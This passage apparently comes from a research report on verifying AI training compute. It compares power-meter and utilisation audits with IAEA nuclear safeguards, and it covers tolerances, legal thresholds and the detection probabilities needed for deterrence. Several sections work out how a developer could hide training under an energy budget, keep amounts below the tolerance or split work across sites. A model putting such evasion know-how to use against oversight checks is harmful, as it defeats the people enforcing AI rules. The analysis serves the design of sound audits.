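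Baker and colleagues mostly propose ways to narrow the range of plausible utilisation. The auditor can use public and private data on what developers have achieved with similar jobs on similar clusters, or model the declared job in detail to find the best rate the hardware allows. They warn that significant error may remain. They also propose helping slower developers catch up, and add that payment could offset the political drawbacks of transferring technology and that only a limited amount of efficiency is left to transfer.

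Help of this kind would have to bring developers very close together. Suppose it raised every developer to between 48% and 50%, and the auditor assumed 50%. A developer at 48% would have only 4% of its chip-hours unexplained, but its false alarm probability would still rise from 5% to about 20%.

Some inefficiency also has a good reason. A company that promises its customers fast answers may have to run its chips below their maximum throughput. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor could confirm this by checking how quickly answers reach customers.

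The dilemma is milder for nuclear inspectors, because they can still measure the extra plutonium that a badly run plant leaves in its pipes and waste drums.

### What a perfect power meter could miss

A waiting chip uses less electricity than a busy one, so power readings can help distinguish the two. Kimpson and colleagues tested the limits of this method by assuming a meter with no noise. Any uncertainty that remains under that assumption is ambiguity the developer controls, and a better meter cannot reduce it.

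Their model of a chip's power draw is

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The meter records only energy, and the energy used per operation is not a fixed property of the chip. On the A100 it varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format, 1.9 with the values being multiplied, and 1.04 with where the data were stored. Supply voltage, which could not be varied in these measurements, is estimated to add another factor of about 1.5. A given amount of energy is therefore consistent with a wide range of operation counts.

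To avoid accusing honest developers, the auditor has to accept any energy total that the declared work could have produced, up to the most expensive way of running it. If the work actually used less, the difference could have powered something else. The most that could be hidden on this energy budget is

(spread in energy per declared operation × declared operations + spread in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

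Hidden work is also limited by the chip time that declared work leaves free. The most work that can be hidden is set by the smaller of the energy and time limits. More declared work raises the energy limit but lowers the time limit, so the worst case occurs at an intermediate amount of declared work.

For the headline result, the auditor knows only that the declared work ran in the declared 16-bit format. On the A100, the energy per declared operation then varied by 1.09 picojoules, a hidden operation used at least 0.51 picojoules, and overhead varied by about 41 watts. The worst case comes when declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, meaning the operations it could perform in the declared format. The energy limit on hidden work is then 1.16 times capacity, with 0.90 from the declared work and 0.26 from overhead. The time limit is also 1.16 (58% × 2), because the A100 can run 8-bit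 operations at twice the 16-bit rate. This difference in speed is why the figure can exceed 1.

The site in the running example has a capacity of 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, and its declared work uses 37% of that, which is near the worst case. A bound of 1.16 times capacity would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost three times the measured total. This conversion is only illustrative, because the example's chips are not A100s and nobody has shown that the bound scales from one chip to a whole site.

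The bound is deliberately pessimistic. It gives every unknown the value most favourable to the developer, and it may be that no real schedule of work can combine all those values. To test how much of the bound was achievable, Kimpson and colleagues built runs that contained extra work but used the same total energy as honest ones. The most they hid was 0.41 of capacity. With a perfect meter and a confirmed number format, the true limit for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure would be 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations in the running example, about as much as the measured total.

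### What the auditor would need to know

The bound falls as the auditor learns more or can justify stronger assumptions. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| Added condition | Bound, as a share of capacity | Running example (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared number format confirmed | 1.16 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Declared work re-run at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
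| Hidden work at least as costly per operation as a realistic AI workload | 0.071 | 8.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Overhead typical of a chip in continuous use | 0.059 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ |

The auditor can re-run the declared work to find how much energy it should have used, which removes most of the spread. The remaining error comes from differences between the auditor's chips and the developer's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, guided by their comparison of identical A100s. With 0.2 picojoules, which they use to represent chips from different manufacturers, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

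This step also requires knowing what clock speed the developer's chips ran at, because the supply voltage changes with it. The chip could report its own speed, the site could lock it, or an antenna near the rack might detect it, but none of these methods is ready for use. Without one of them, re-running the work leaves the bound at around 1.

The largest remaining drop comes from an assumption about the hidden work. The 0.51-picojoule figure comes from multiplying zeros, which does nothing useful. To get a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, on real text in two configurations. The more efficient one used 2.5 picojoules per operation, so the same spare energy would allow only a fifth as many operations. But they do not claim that all useful computation needs this much energy, and an auditor who relied on the higher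 figure would have to show that no kind of training uses less.

A more modest assumption is that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, which they consider highly likely for a frontier model. That lowers the first figure from 1.16 to 0.66 and the figure after re-running from 0.34 to 0.23.

In the strictest case, about 70% of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about overhead. A trusted sensor that measured overhead directly would halve the bound to 0.030, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in the running example. At a real site, however, a meter on the power feed would also record cooling and power-conversion losses, which would widen the bound. All the measurements come from a single chip model, and Kimpson and colleagues leave the calculation for a facility with many chips as an open problem.

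The auditor has to add this kind of ambiguity in full, because a developer who is hiding work will choose the favourable end of the range every time. Honest errors belong in the quadrature sum, since they are as likely to help the developer as to hurt. Suppose the strictest bound held and all other errors came to only 1% of the measured total, or 5 × 10²³ FLOP. At a 5% false alarm probability and 95% detection, the smallest reliably detectable amount would be 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the ambiguity plus 3.29 × 5 × 10²³ for the noise, or about 9 × 10²⁴ in all. Combining the two in quadrature would have given 7.5 × 10²⁴, which overstates the audit's sensitivity.

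### Agreed error figures in nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks declared nuclear material around the world. Its *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the error to expect from each type of instrument and material, so inspectors do not have to create an error budget for each visit. The values are goals rather than legal requirements, and they describe what a typical plant laboratory or inspector should achieve under normal conditions.

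The range is wide, as these totals show.

| Measurement | Random | Systematic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing on an electronic balance | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Plutonium in a can of oxide, by neutron counting | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Plutonium in a waste drum, by neutron counting | 10% | 5% | 11.2% |

At a meeting on the 2010 edition, some experts questioned the need to list random and systematic errors separately, since laboratories normally report a single uncertainty for each result. The inspectorate's evaluators replied that they add up many measurements to get a plant's balance, and that the two kinds of error behave differently in a sum. The experts agreed to keep both columns and add a third for the total. Compute auditors also add up measurements across many chips and months, so they would need the same two columns.

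The IAEA derives most of its figures from more than 30 years of paired measurements, in which an inspector and an operator measured the same item. Its analysts make a first estimate, and specialists from laboratories, plants and national authorities review it. Where there are too few pairs, the tables give a provisional value based on technical judgement or leave the space blank. The table for measuring total uranium or plutonium by gamma rays has values in only one row.

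Compute auditing has some candidate figures for such a table, including the 2–3% spread between identical A100s and the 10.4% median error on the V100s. These figures came from individual experiments on a few chips, and no group of developers and inspectors has reviewed whether they are achievable in the field. A table built the IAEA's way would also need paired records, and none are public yet. Trial audits with cooperative developers could start producing them.

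A compute table would go out of date faster than the nuclear one because a new chip or software update can change both utilisation and energy per operation within months, while plutonium's physical properties stay the same. The IAEA has revised its nuclear values about once a decade, and the experts behind the latest edition proposed moving to continuous review. The compute table would also need an extra column showing how far a developer could deliberately shift each measurement.

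## How much hidden compute would matter

In the running example, the auditor can reliably catch a developer who hides 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. That is good enough only if hiding less would do little harm. How much hidden compute it takes to do harm depends on the state of AI and the purpose of the rule, so auditors cannot find the answer by measuring compute more accurately.

### Significant, detectable and tolerated amounts

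The significant amount is the hidden compute large enough to produce the outcome that the rule exists to prevent, such as a model above a treaty's size limit. An audit is adequate only if its smallest reliably detectable amount is below the significant amount. With a 5% false alarm probability and 95% detection, this means

3.29 × σ < significant amount.

A tolerance below the significant amount can still be too loose. If 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is significant, an auditor using the example's tolerance of 4.1 × 10²⁴ would catch a violation of exactly 5 × 10²⁴ only 64% of the time.

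If an audit fails this test, the auditor can try to reduce σ, or accept more false alarms or more misses. Raising the amount that counts as significant would also make the audit pass, but the developer could still hide just as much compute.

The amount of hidden compute that matters can be much smaller than the legal limit. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP per model. A developer who trains a model entirely in secret has to hide more than 10²⁵ FLOP to break the cap, but one who openly trains a model to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then continues in secret can break it by hiding just over 10²⁴ FLOP.

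### A bomb's worth of plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have an official figure, the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Cochran (2005) explains in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that these figures allow for material lost during conversion and manufacturing. The IAEA's technical advisers proposed numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

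Even these figures are disputed. Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. They estimated that a highly skilled builder needs only 1 kg of plutonium for a 1-kiloton bomb, while a builder with little technical capability needs 6 kg for a 20-kiloton bomb. The right figure therefore depends on how skilled the builder is and how powerful the bomb has to be.

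But physics keeps the disputed quantity within a fairly narrow range. The IAEA's figure for plutonium was still 8 kg when *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reviewed the agency's inspections.

### Why compute has no fixed equivalent

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as algorithms improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1, as recent examples. As an illustration, if the requirement halved every year, a significant amount of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, and the audit in the running example would no longer be adequate.

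A developer can also start from an existing model and hide only the additional training. Erben and colleagues warn that companies could keep reusing the same base model and improve it with later training that uses little compute. They think that lowering the legal threshold far enough to catch this would cover a very large number of models and still not reliably identify the most capable ones. Plutonium accounting doesn't have this problem, because nobody can copy a finished bomb and improve it with a few more grams.

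How much hidden compute matters also depends on the kind of training. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). An auditor who sees only an unexplained total cannot tell which kind of training it was.

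Some rules would need a significant amount that rises over time. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, regardless of what those models can do. They expect training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year, so regulators would have to raise the threshold along with it to keep the number of models steady. A rule against a particular dangerous capability would instead need a threshold that falls. Rule writers therefore have to decide which kind of rule they want before an auditor can set a tolerance.

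### How much training would fit in the gap

Known training runs give a sense of scale. Rahman lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵, both from figures the developers reported. For OpenAI's models, he uses estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 from the research group Epoch AI.

The smallest reliably detectable amount in the running example, 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is enough for about two and a half training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. It is 39% of the estimate for GPT-4, 22% of Llama's total and 12% of the estimate for GPT-5. Hiding a single DeepSeek-V3-sized run would take about 3,200 of the site's 48,000 chips for the month, and the auditor would have only a 37% chance of raising an alarm. If algorithms have improved since DeepSeek trained V3, the same compute would now produce a better model.

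Hidden reinforcement learning is harder to place on this scale, because few companies publish how much compute they use for it. Erben and colleagues found that, among the companies with specialised reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Suppose a reinforcement learning phase used a tenth as much compute as all of DeepSeek-V3's training, or 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. It would take about 25 such phases to reach 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer hid one, the auditor would raise an alarm 6.5% of the time, compared with 5% if it hid nothing.

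Legal and proposed thresholds could also serve as the significant amount. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its provider takes on extra duties. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues' 2025 treaty proposal is much stricter. As Rahman describes it, the treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or fine-tuning an existing one with more than 10²³. It would allow training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under monitoring.

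European rules also make a company that modifies someone else's model responsible for it as a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure for one of the most capable models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. DeepSeek-V3's training used the same amount of compute.

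The table treats each figure as the significant amount. The third column gives the largest σ, as a share of the measured total, at which the monthly audit would be adequate. In the running example, σ is 5%.

| Significant amount (FLOP) | Origin of the figure | Largest adequate σ | Chance of detection in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Proposed treaty limit on fine-tuning | 0.06% | 5.4% |
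| 10²⁴ | Proposed treaty limit on new models | 0.6% | 11% |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3, or a third of the EU threshold | 2.0% | 37% |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold | 6.1% | 99% |

The audit is adequate only for the EU threshold. The proposed limit on fine-tuning is 10²³ operations, which the site's 48,000 chips can do in under an hour and a half, so the auditor would need to reduce σ by a factor of about 80 to enforce it. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is twice what the site does in a month, so a developer would have to hide work for several months or at several sites to reach it.

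Even the result for the EU threshold depends on the assumption that σ is 5%. Under the previous section's power-reading bounds, the audit would be barely adequate in the strictest case and far from adequate if the auditor had confirmed only the number format.

### Margins that officials and researchers have suggested

European regulators already accept a margin of error in the compute figures they receive. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025), published that July, let companies estimate a model's training compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission explains that precise estimates can be difficult to obtain, for example before training is complete. Companies still have to document their assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says in its *General FAQ*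 that it will base enforcement on them.

The 30% margin is an allowance for a company's own honest estimate, so it does not establish how large a gap an inspector should ignore. It would be very loose as an audit tolerance. Thirty per cent of the 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP declared in the running example is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5.5σ. The auditor would almost never raise a false alarm, but a developer would have to hide about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the EU threshold, before the chance of detection reached 95%.

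An auditor also could not treat the figure a company reports under the AI Act as its declared compute. The Commission lets companies leave out model evaluations, exploratory research, recomputation and the training of separate reward models (which score outputs during reinforcement learning). All of these use chip time, so even an honest company would have a large gap unless it declared them separately.

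Erben and colleagues consider how a regulator could check a reported total. Companies would make one estimate from their hardware use and another from the model's size and training data, and the regulator would compare the two. A difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of non-compliance. The study is cautious because the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two even without fraud, at least when outsiders have to guess some inputs. They agree much better with full information. For Llama 3.1-405B, the simple formula based on parameters and tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

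With a tolerance of a factor of ten, an audit would catch only gross misreporting. If the chips in the running example did 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a developer could declare 5 × 10²⁴ and stay within the limit, leaving 90% of the work unexplained. Even a factor of two would allow half of the work to go unexplained. Under Erben and colleagues' proposal, the regulator could still ask for a detailed justification of each estimate when the discrepancy is below the limit. They also acknowledge that comparing the company's own figures would not expose fraudulent reporting, which someone would need access to the hardware to detect.

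The factor of two in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) has a different origin. The paper proposes that chips save copies of a model's parameters at random moments for inspectors to examine later. The scheme guarantees a high chance of detection only for training runs of at least twice the legal limit. A copy saved before the run reached the limit doesn't show a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, and chips are very unlikely to save one just after the limit. If the run continues to twice the limit, any copy from its second half shows a violation, and inspectors have a good chance of finding one.

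Shavit notes that regulators can remove the factor of two by halving the limit they enforce, though some runs that were meant to be legal would then count as violations. Shavit also argues that missing a smaller violation may not matter much, because research on scaling suggests that a model's prediction error falls only logarithmically, at best, as compute increases.

That argument is reasonable for a developer who lets a permitted run go somewhat over the limit, but much weaker for a hidden model trained from scratch. In the running example, 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is only 18% of the declared run, and adding it to that run might improve the model very little. But the same compute could produce two complete models the size of DeepSeek-V3.

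### Percentages and absolute amounts

A tolerance expressed as a percentage or a ratio permits more hidden compute as data centres grow. If σ stays at 5% of the measured total, the smallest reliably detectable amount grows in proportion to the site. With 480,000 chips instead of 48,000, that amount is 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, which is 25 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and more than the estimate for GPT-5.

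If the significant amount is 10²⁵ FLOP, a monthly audit with a σ of 5% stops being adequate once a site has about 59,000 chips. Some sites passed that size years ago. Erben and colleagues report that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024.

At the site with 480,000 chips, the auditor has to measure more precisely, reducing σ to about 0.6% of the total if 10²⁵ FLOP is the significant amount. Keeping the tolerance at 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere would not solve the problem, because σ at this site is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An honest developer would trigger an alarm in 43% of audits, and a developer would still have to hide 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the chance of detection reached 95%.

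A developer could also evade an absolute tolerance for each site by splitting hidden compute across sites. With ten sites, it could hide 3 × 10²⁴ at each, below the tolerance everywhere, for a total of 3 × 10²⁵. Shavit describes a similar problem, in which a government makes several companies contribute to one secret run, and suggests that an international inspectorate treat them all as a single large developer. For a compute audit, this would mean adding up the gaps across sites and comparing the sum with one significant amount.

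Percentages are still the natural way to describe measurement error, because most of the errors in the previous section grow with the total. A percentage tolerance can also suit a rule aimed at the largest models of the day. If the biggest training runs and the biggest sites both grow fourfold, a fixed percentage of a site's compute remains the same fraction of a leading model's training compute. A rule against a particular capability needs an absolute significant amount, and the required precision becomes stricter every year. If a site's compute grows fourfold in one year while better algorithms halve the significant amount from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴, the largest adequate σ falls from 6.1% to 0.8%.

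### The large plutonium plant

Nuclear inspectors have had this problem for decades at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plants. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes his argument, which used Japan's Rokkasho plant as an example.

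The Rokkasho plant's planned capacity was 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is only about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through each year, while the measurement error was typically around 1%. Using the same factor of 3.29 as in the running example, the IAEA calculated that the smallest loss it could expect to detect was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. By the formula used throughout this reference, an inspector would raise an alarm about 6% of the time if 8 kg were missing, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

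The table compares the plant with two compute sites. The plant's throughput follows from the other figures. For both compute sites, σ is 5% and the significant amount is 10²⁵ FLOP. An audit is adequate if the ratio in the last column is below 1.

| Site and audit period | Throughput | Smallest reliably detectable amount | Significant amount | Detectable ÷ significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium plant, one year | 7,500 kg | 246 kg | 8 kg | 31 |
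| 48,000 chips, one month | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.8 |
| 480,000 chips, one month | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.2 |

The plant has the smallest percentage error but by far the worst ratio, so a small percentage error is little evidence that an audit is adequate.

The IAEA responded by temporarily adopting a more relaxed goal, based on what its measurements could detect at each plant. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency had lowered the standard until existing inspections could meet it. By 2005 the agency had apparently stopped using the relaxed goal. Lyman writes that this change could be seen either as an attempt to tighten standards or as a way of concealing how little the accounting could detect. Compute auditors would face a similar temptation to call 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP significant because that was what they could detect.

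Later reviews found that measurement had hardly improved. Lyman, and then Kuperman and colleagues, noted that the IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was still 1% in 2001, the figure Miller had used. Both reviews are by critics of the agency, but they also discuss several ways around the problem.

One way to detect smaller losses is to check the accounts more often, so less material passes between checks. Miller showed that weekly accounts could reveal the sudden removal of 8 kg. About 144 kg passes through the plant in a week, and 3.29 times a 1% error on that is 4.7 kg, ignoring errors in measuring what is inside the plant at the start and end. But emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so inspectors have to estimate the material still in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs.

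An accident at Britain's Thorp plant raised doubts about how well frequent accounting works. In 2001, the operator and European inspectors had described the plant's system as fully operational. A pipe later leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed the loss for eight months. The plant's accounting department did give the first sign of trouble, but far later than a working system of frequent checks should have. Compute auditors have the advantage that they can read meters and logs every week without stopping the chips. Whether weekly audits would catch slow, steady hiding depends on the errors that persist from one week to the next.

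Inspectors also use seals and cameras so they don't rely on the accounts alone. Kuperman and colleagues consider these useful but insufficient, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and tanks to watch. A data centre may be easier to divide up, because inspectors need less precision for groups of chips they have confirmed are too poorly connected to join a large training run.

The IAEA has also looked at a country's nuclear activities as a whole. Someone who diverts plutonium still has to turn it into a weapon, which usually requires a secret facility. If the agency is confident that a country has no such facilities, it may do less accounting at the declared plants. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that inspectors can find every secret facility or be sure that a country isn't sending the material abroad for processing.

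This last approach would give a compute auditor much less protection. Hidden training needs no second facility, because the training chips themselves produce the finished model. Shavit points out that the developer can then copy the model undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

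## What detection probability to demand

The examples so far have used a 95% detection probability and a 5% false alarm probability, but this report has not justified either number. An auditor could borrow both from nuclear inspection, choose the threshold that minimizes the average harm from errors, or calculate how likely detection must be to remove the incentive to cheat. For the same site, these methods can give required detection probabilities as far apart as 10% and 99%.

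### Borrowing the numbers from nuclear inspection

The IAEA's stated objective is to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in good time, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. Cochran describes how the agency's safeguards advisory group turned this objective into four numbers: a significant quantity, a detection time, a detection probability and a false alarm probability. The group offered its 1977 values only as provisional guidelines, and the agency accepted them as guidelines rather than requirements.

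Analysts then used such goals as inputs. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, assumed 95% detection and 5% false alarms for plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. They found that material accounting tended to fall short of the planned detection probability unless the plant was small or the measurements were very good. The amount to detect was 2,500 kg of uranium. σ was about 600 kg at a plant processing 200 tonnes a year and 1,800 kg at one processing 600 tonnes. With a 5% false alarm probability, the detection formula gives about 99% for the smaller plant and 40% for the larger one. This simplified calculation leaves out the inspectors' own measurement errors.

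Because of shortfalls like this, people disagree about whether the goals should be binding performance standards. A binding standard would put the agency in breach at every large plant, whatever its inspectors did. But if the goals are only guidelines, nothing happens when inspections miss them, and the agency can relax them when they become inconvenient. Kuperman and colleagues made this complaint about the relaxed goal for large plutonium plants. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

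Cochran also doubts that meeting the IAEA's goals would be enough. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, yet its goal is to detect the loss of the metal within a month. He considers even a month far too short for diplomatic pressure to work.

The argument for using a 95% detection probability and a 5% false alarm rate in compute audits assumes that a number fixed in advance is harder to manipulate in a particular case, which is plausible. It also assumes that a number chosen for uranium and plutonium suits compute, and there is little reason to believe that. The 95% figure does not reflect the harm that hidden training could do or the damage from a false accusation. The frequency of audits differs too. At a 5% false alarm rate, an honest plant with one balance a year has a false alarm every 20 years on average, but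 an honest data centre with monthly audits has one every 20 months. Writers on AI verification have not settled on 95% either. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) uses 90% to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine, and Shavit also aims for 90%.

### Minimising the cost of errors

An auditor could instead choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss. This requires estimates of the probability q that a developer is cheating in a given audit, the amount M that a cheating developer hides, the loss F from a false alarm and the loss L from a miss. F includes the cost of investigating an honest developer, and L is the extra harm done when a violation goes undetected.

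The expected cost of one audit is then

(1 − q) × F × [1 − Φ(T/σ)] + q × L × Φ((T − M)/σ).

The first part is the cost of false alarms and the second is the cost of misses. Raising the threshold T slightly reduces the first and increases the second. At the cheapest threshold the two changes are equal, so

(1 − q) × F × φ(T/σ) = q × L × φ((T − M)/σ),

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, which is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Moving the two heights to one side and taking logarithms gives

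(2TM − M²) ÷ 2σ² = ln[(1 − q)F ÷ (qL)],

and solving for T gives

T = M/2 + (σ²/M) × ln[(1 − q)F ÷ (qL)].

M/2 is the midpoint between the centers of the honest and cheating bell curves. The second term raises the threshold above this midpoint when violations are rare or false alarms are harmful, and lowers it when missed violations are very harmful.

The table shows the result for the running example if one audit in 100 involves a developer hiding 3.29σ.

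| Cost of a miss | Threshold | FLOP | False alarm probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 2.34σ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1% | 83% |
| 100 false alarms | 1.64σ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.94σ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 17% | 99% |

The middle row is almost exactly the conventional rule. An agency that adopts 5% and 95%, and believes that one audit in 100 involves a violation of this size, is acting as if a miss were about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, or about 1,000 times as bad if it believes the figure is one in 1,000. The gap of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the running example would raise an alarm only under the rule in the last row.

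Lathrop (1981), in *Performance Indices to Aid Nuclear Material Safeguard Management Decisions*, proposed the same rule in a different form. An inspector should raise an alarm when the odds of a diversion, given the evidence, are at least F/L. He accepted that such trade-offs have no agreed objective basis, but argued that anyone running an inspection system makes them anyway, openly or not. He suggested asking the responsible decision-makers for their values and applying them consistently. If politicians insist on a maximum false alarm rate, the same calculation shows how many more violations inspectors would miss because of that limit.

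F may not be constant. Lathrop points out that too many false alarms could lead governments to dismantle the whole system, which in some cases might make a miss preferable to one more false alarm. This risk would be especially high for a compute audit agency in its first years, before it had any successes to show.

A more basic problem is that q depends on the audit. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the agency lowers its estimate of q from 1% to 0.1% after several quiet years. The formula then raises the threshold to 2.34σ, and detection falls from 95% to 83%. If the agency later lowers q to 0.01%, detection falls to 60%. A developer that stayed honest because of the original threshold may decide that hiding compute has become worthwhile. Lathrop's own requirements for a safeguards system include treating the diverter as someone who reacts to the system for their own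 gain, which an estimate of q from past audits does not do.

### Making cheating unprofitable

The deterrence approach starts from the developer's choice. Set the value of staying honest at zero. Let G be the developer's gain if it hides training and the auditor misses it, and P its loss if the auditor catches it. With detection probability d, the expected value of cheating is

(1 − d) × G − d × P,

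which is zero or less when

d ≥ G ÷ (G + P).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives this condition for arms control agreements. The condition assumes that the developer compares average outcomes, knows roughly how likely detection is and believes that the penalty will follow. Whoever writes the rule also has to estimate G and P.

If the penalty is nine times the gain, a detection probability of 10% is enough. For a developer hiding 3.29σ in the running example, the auditor could set the tolerance at 4.57σ, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the hidden amount. Only about one honest audit in 400,000 would raise an alarm, if the bell curve is accurate that far from its centre. If the penalty is only a quarter of the gain, the auditor needs a detection probability of 80%. The tolerance falls to 2.45σ, or 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 0.7% of honest audits raise an alarm. By this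 reasoning, 95% is the right detection probability to demand only if the penalty is a nineteenth of the gain.

False alarms raise the requirement slightly, because they make honesty less attractive. If a false alarm costs an honest developer an amount c, the condition becomes

d ≥ (G + c × a) ÷ (G + P).

With the weak penalty, the required detection probability rises from 80% to 80.8% when the false alarm probability is 5% and c is a fifth of the gain.

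The penalty can be something other than a fine. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development, where the penalty for cheating is that the other country resumes development too. In Gan's example, each country values the pause at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. Cheating gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is detected, so a detection probability of 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%, is enough to deter it. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, not from evidence.

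### When the developer chooses how much to hide

So far the developer could hide either 3.29σ or nothing. A real developer could hide less and face a smaller risk of detection, so the deterrence condition has to hold for every amount worth hiding.

Suppose the gain is proportional to the amount hidden, the auditor uses the conventional threshold of 1.645σ, and the penalty is fixed at a quarter of the gain from hiding 3.29σ. Hiding 3.29σ has a negative expected value, because the auditor would catch it 95% of the time and any probability above 80% is enough to deter it. But the auditor would catch a developer hiding about 1.15σ, or 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 31% of the time. The expected value of hiding that amount is positive, at about 16% of the gain from successfully hiding 3.29σ. To deter every amount, the penalty would have to be slightly more than the gain from hiding 3.29σ, which is about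 four times the original penalty.

Whether this matters depends on how useful the smaller amount is. If anything below the significant amount has little value, the developer will hide at least that much or nothing. With a significant amount of 10²⁵ FLOP, the auditor's 99% detection probability would then easily deter it, even with the weak penalty. If the developer can use every extra operation to improve a product, it has a reason to keep hiding small amounts indefinitely, though each may do little harm.

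Baker and colleagues note that a verification system's overall detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational violator will cheat there. If inspectors have only a 50% chance of finding a secret data centre, raising detection at declared sites from 80% to 95% may achieve nothing. Lathrop's version of the rule also counts the difficulty and expense of each route to a violation. As a simple guide, he suggests that inspectors focus on whichever route is most attractive to the violator, until all routes are about equally attractive. A secret data centre is expensive to build, so inspectors could accept a lower detection probability there than at a site where the chips are already running.

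### Why announcing the rule can help

Game theorists who study inspections have found a reason to publish the tolerance, although keeping it secret might seem safer. The first serious work on inspection games dates from the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms control inspections.

Avenhaus explains the basic logic with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Suppose a fare is €2, a fine is €40 and each check costs €1 (these prices are invented). If nobody checks tickets, nobody buys one. If inspectors check everyone, everyone pays and the checks bring in no fines. In the stable outcome between these extremes, inspectors check 5% of passengers (the fare divided by the fine), so paying and not paying cost the same on average. 2.5% of passengers travel without a ticket (the cost of a check divided by the fine), so the fines just cover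 the cost of the checks.

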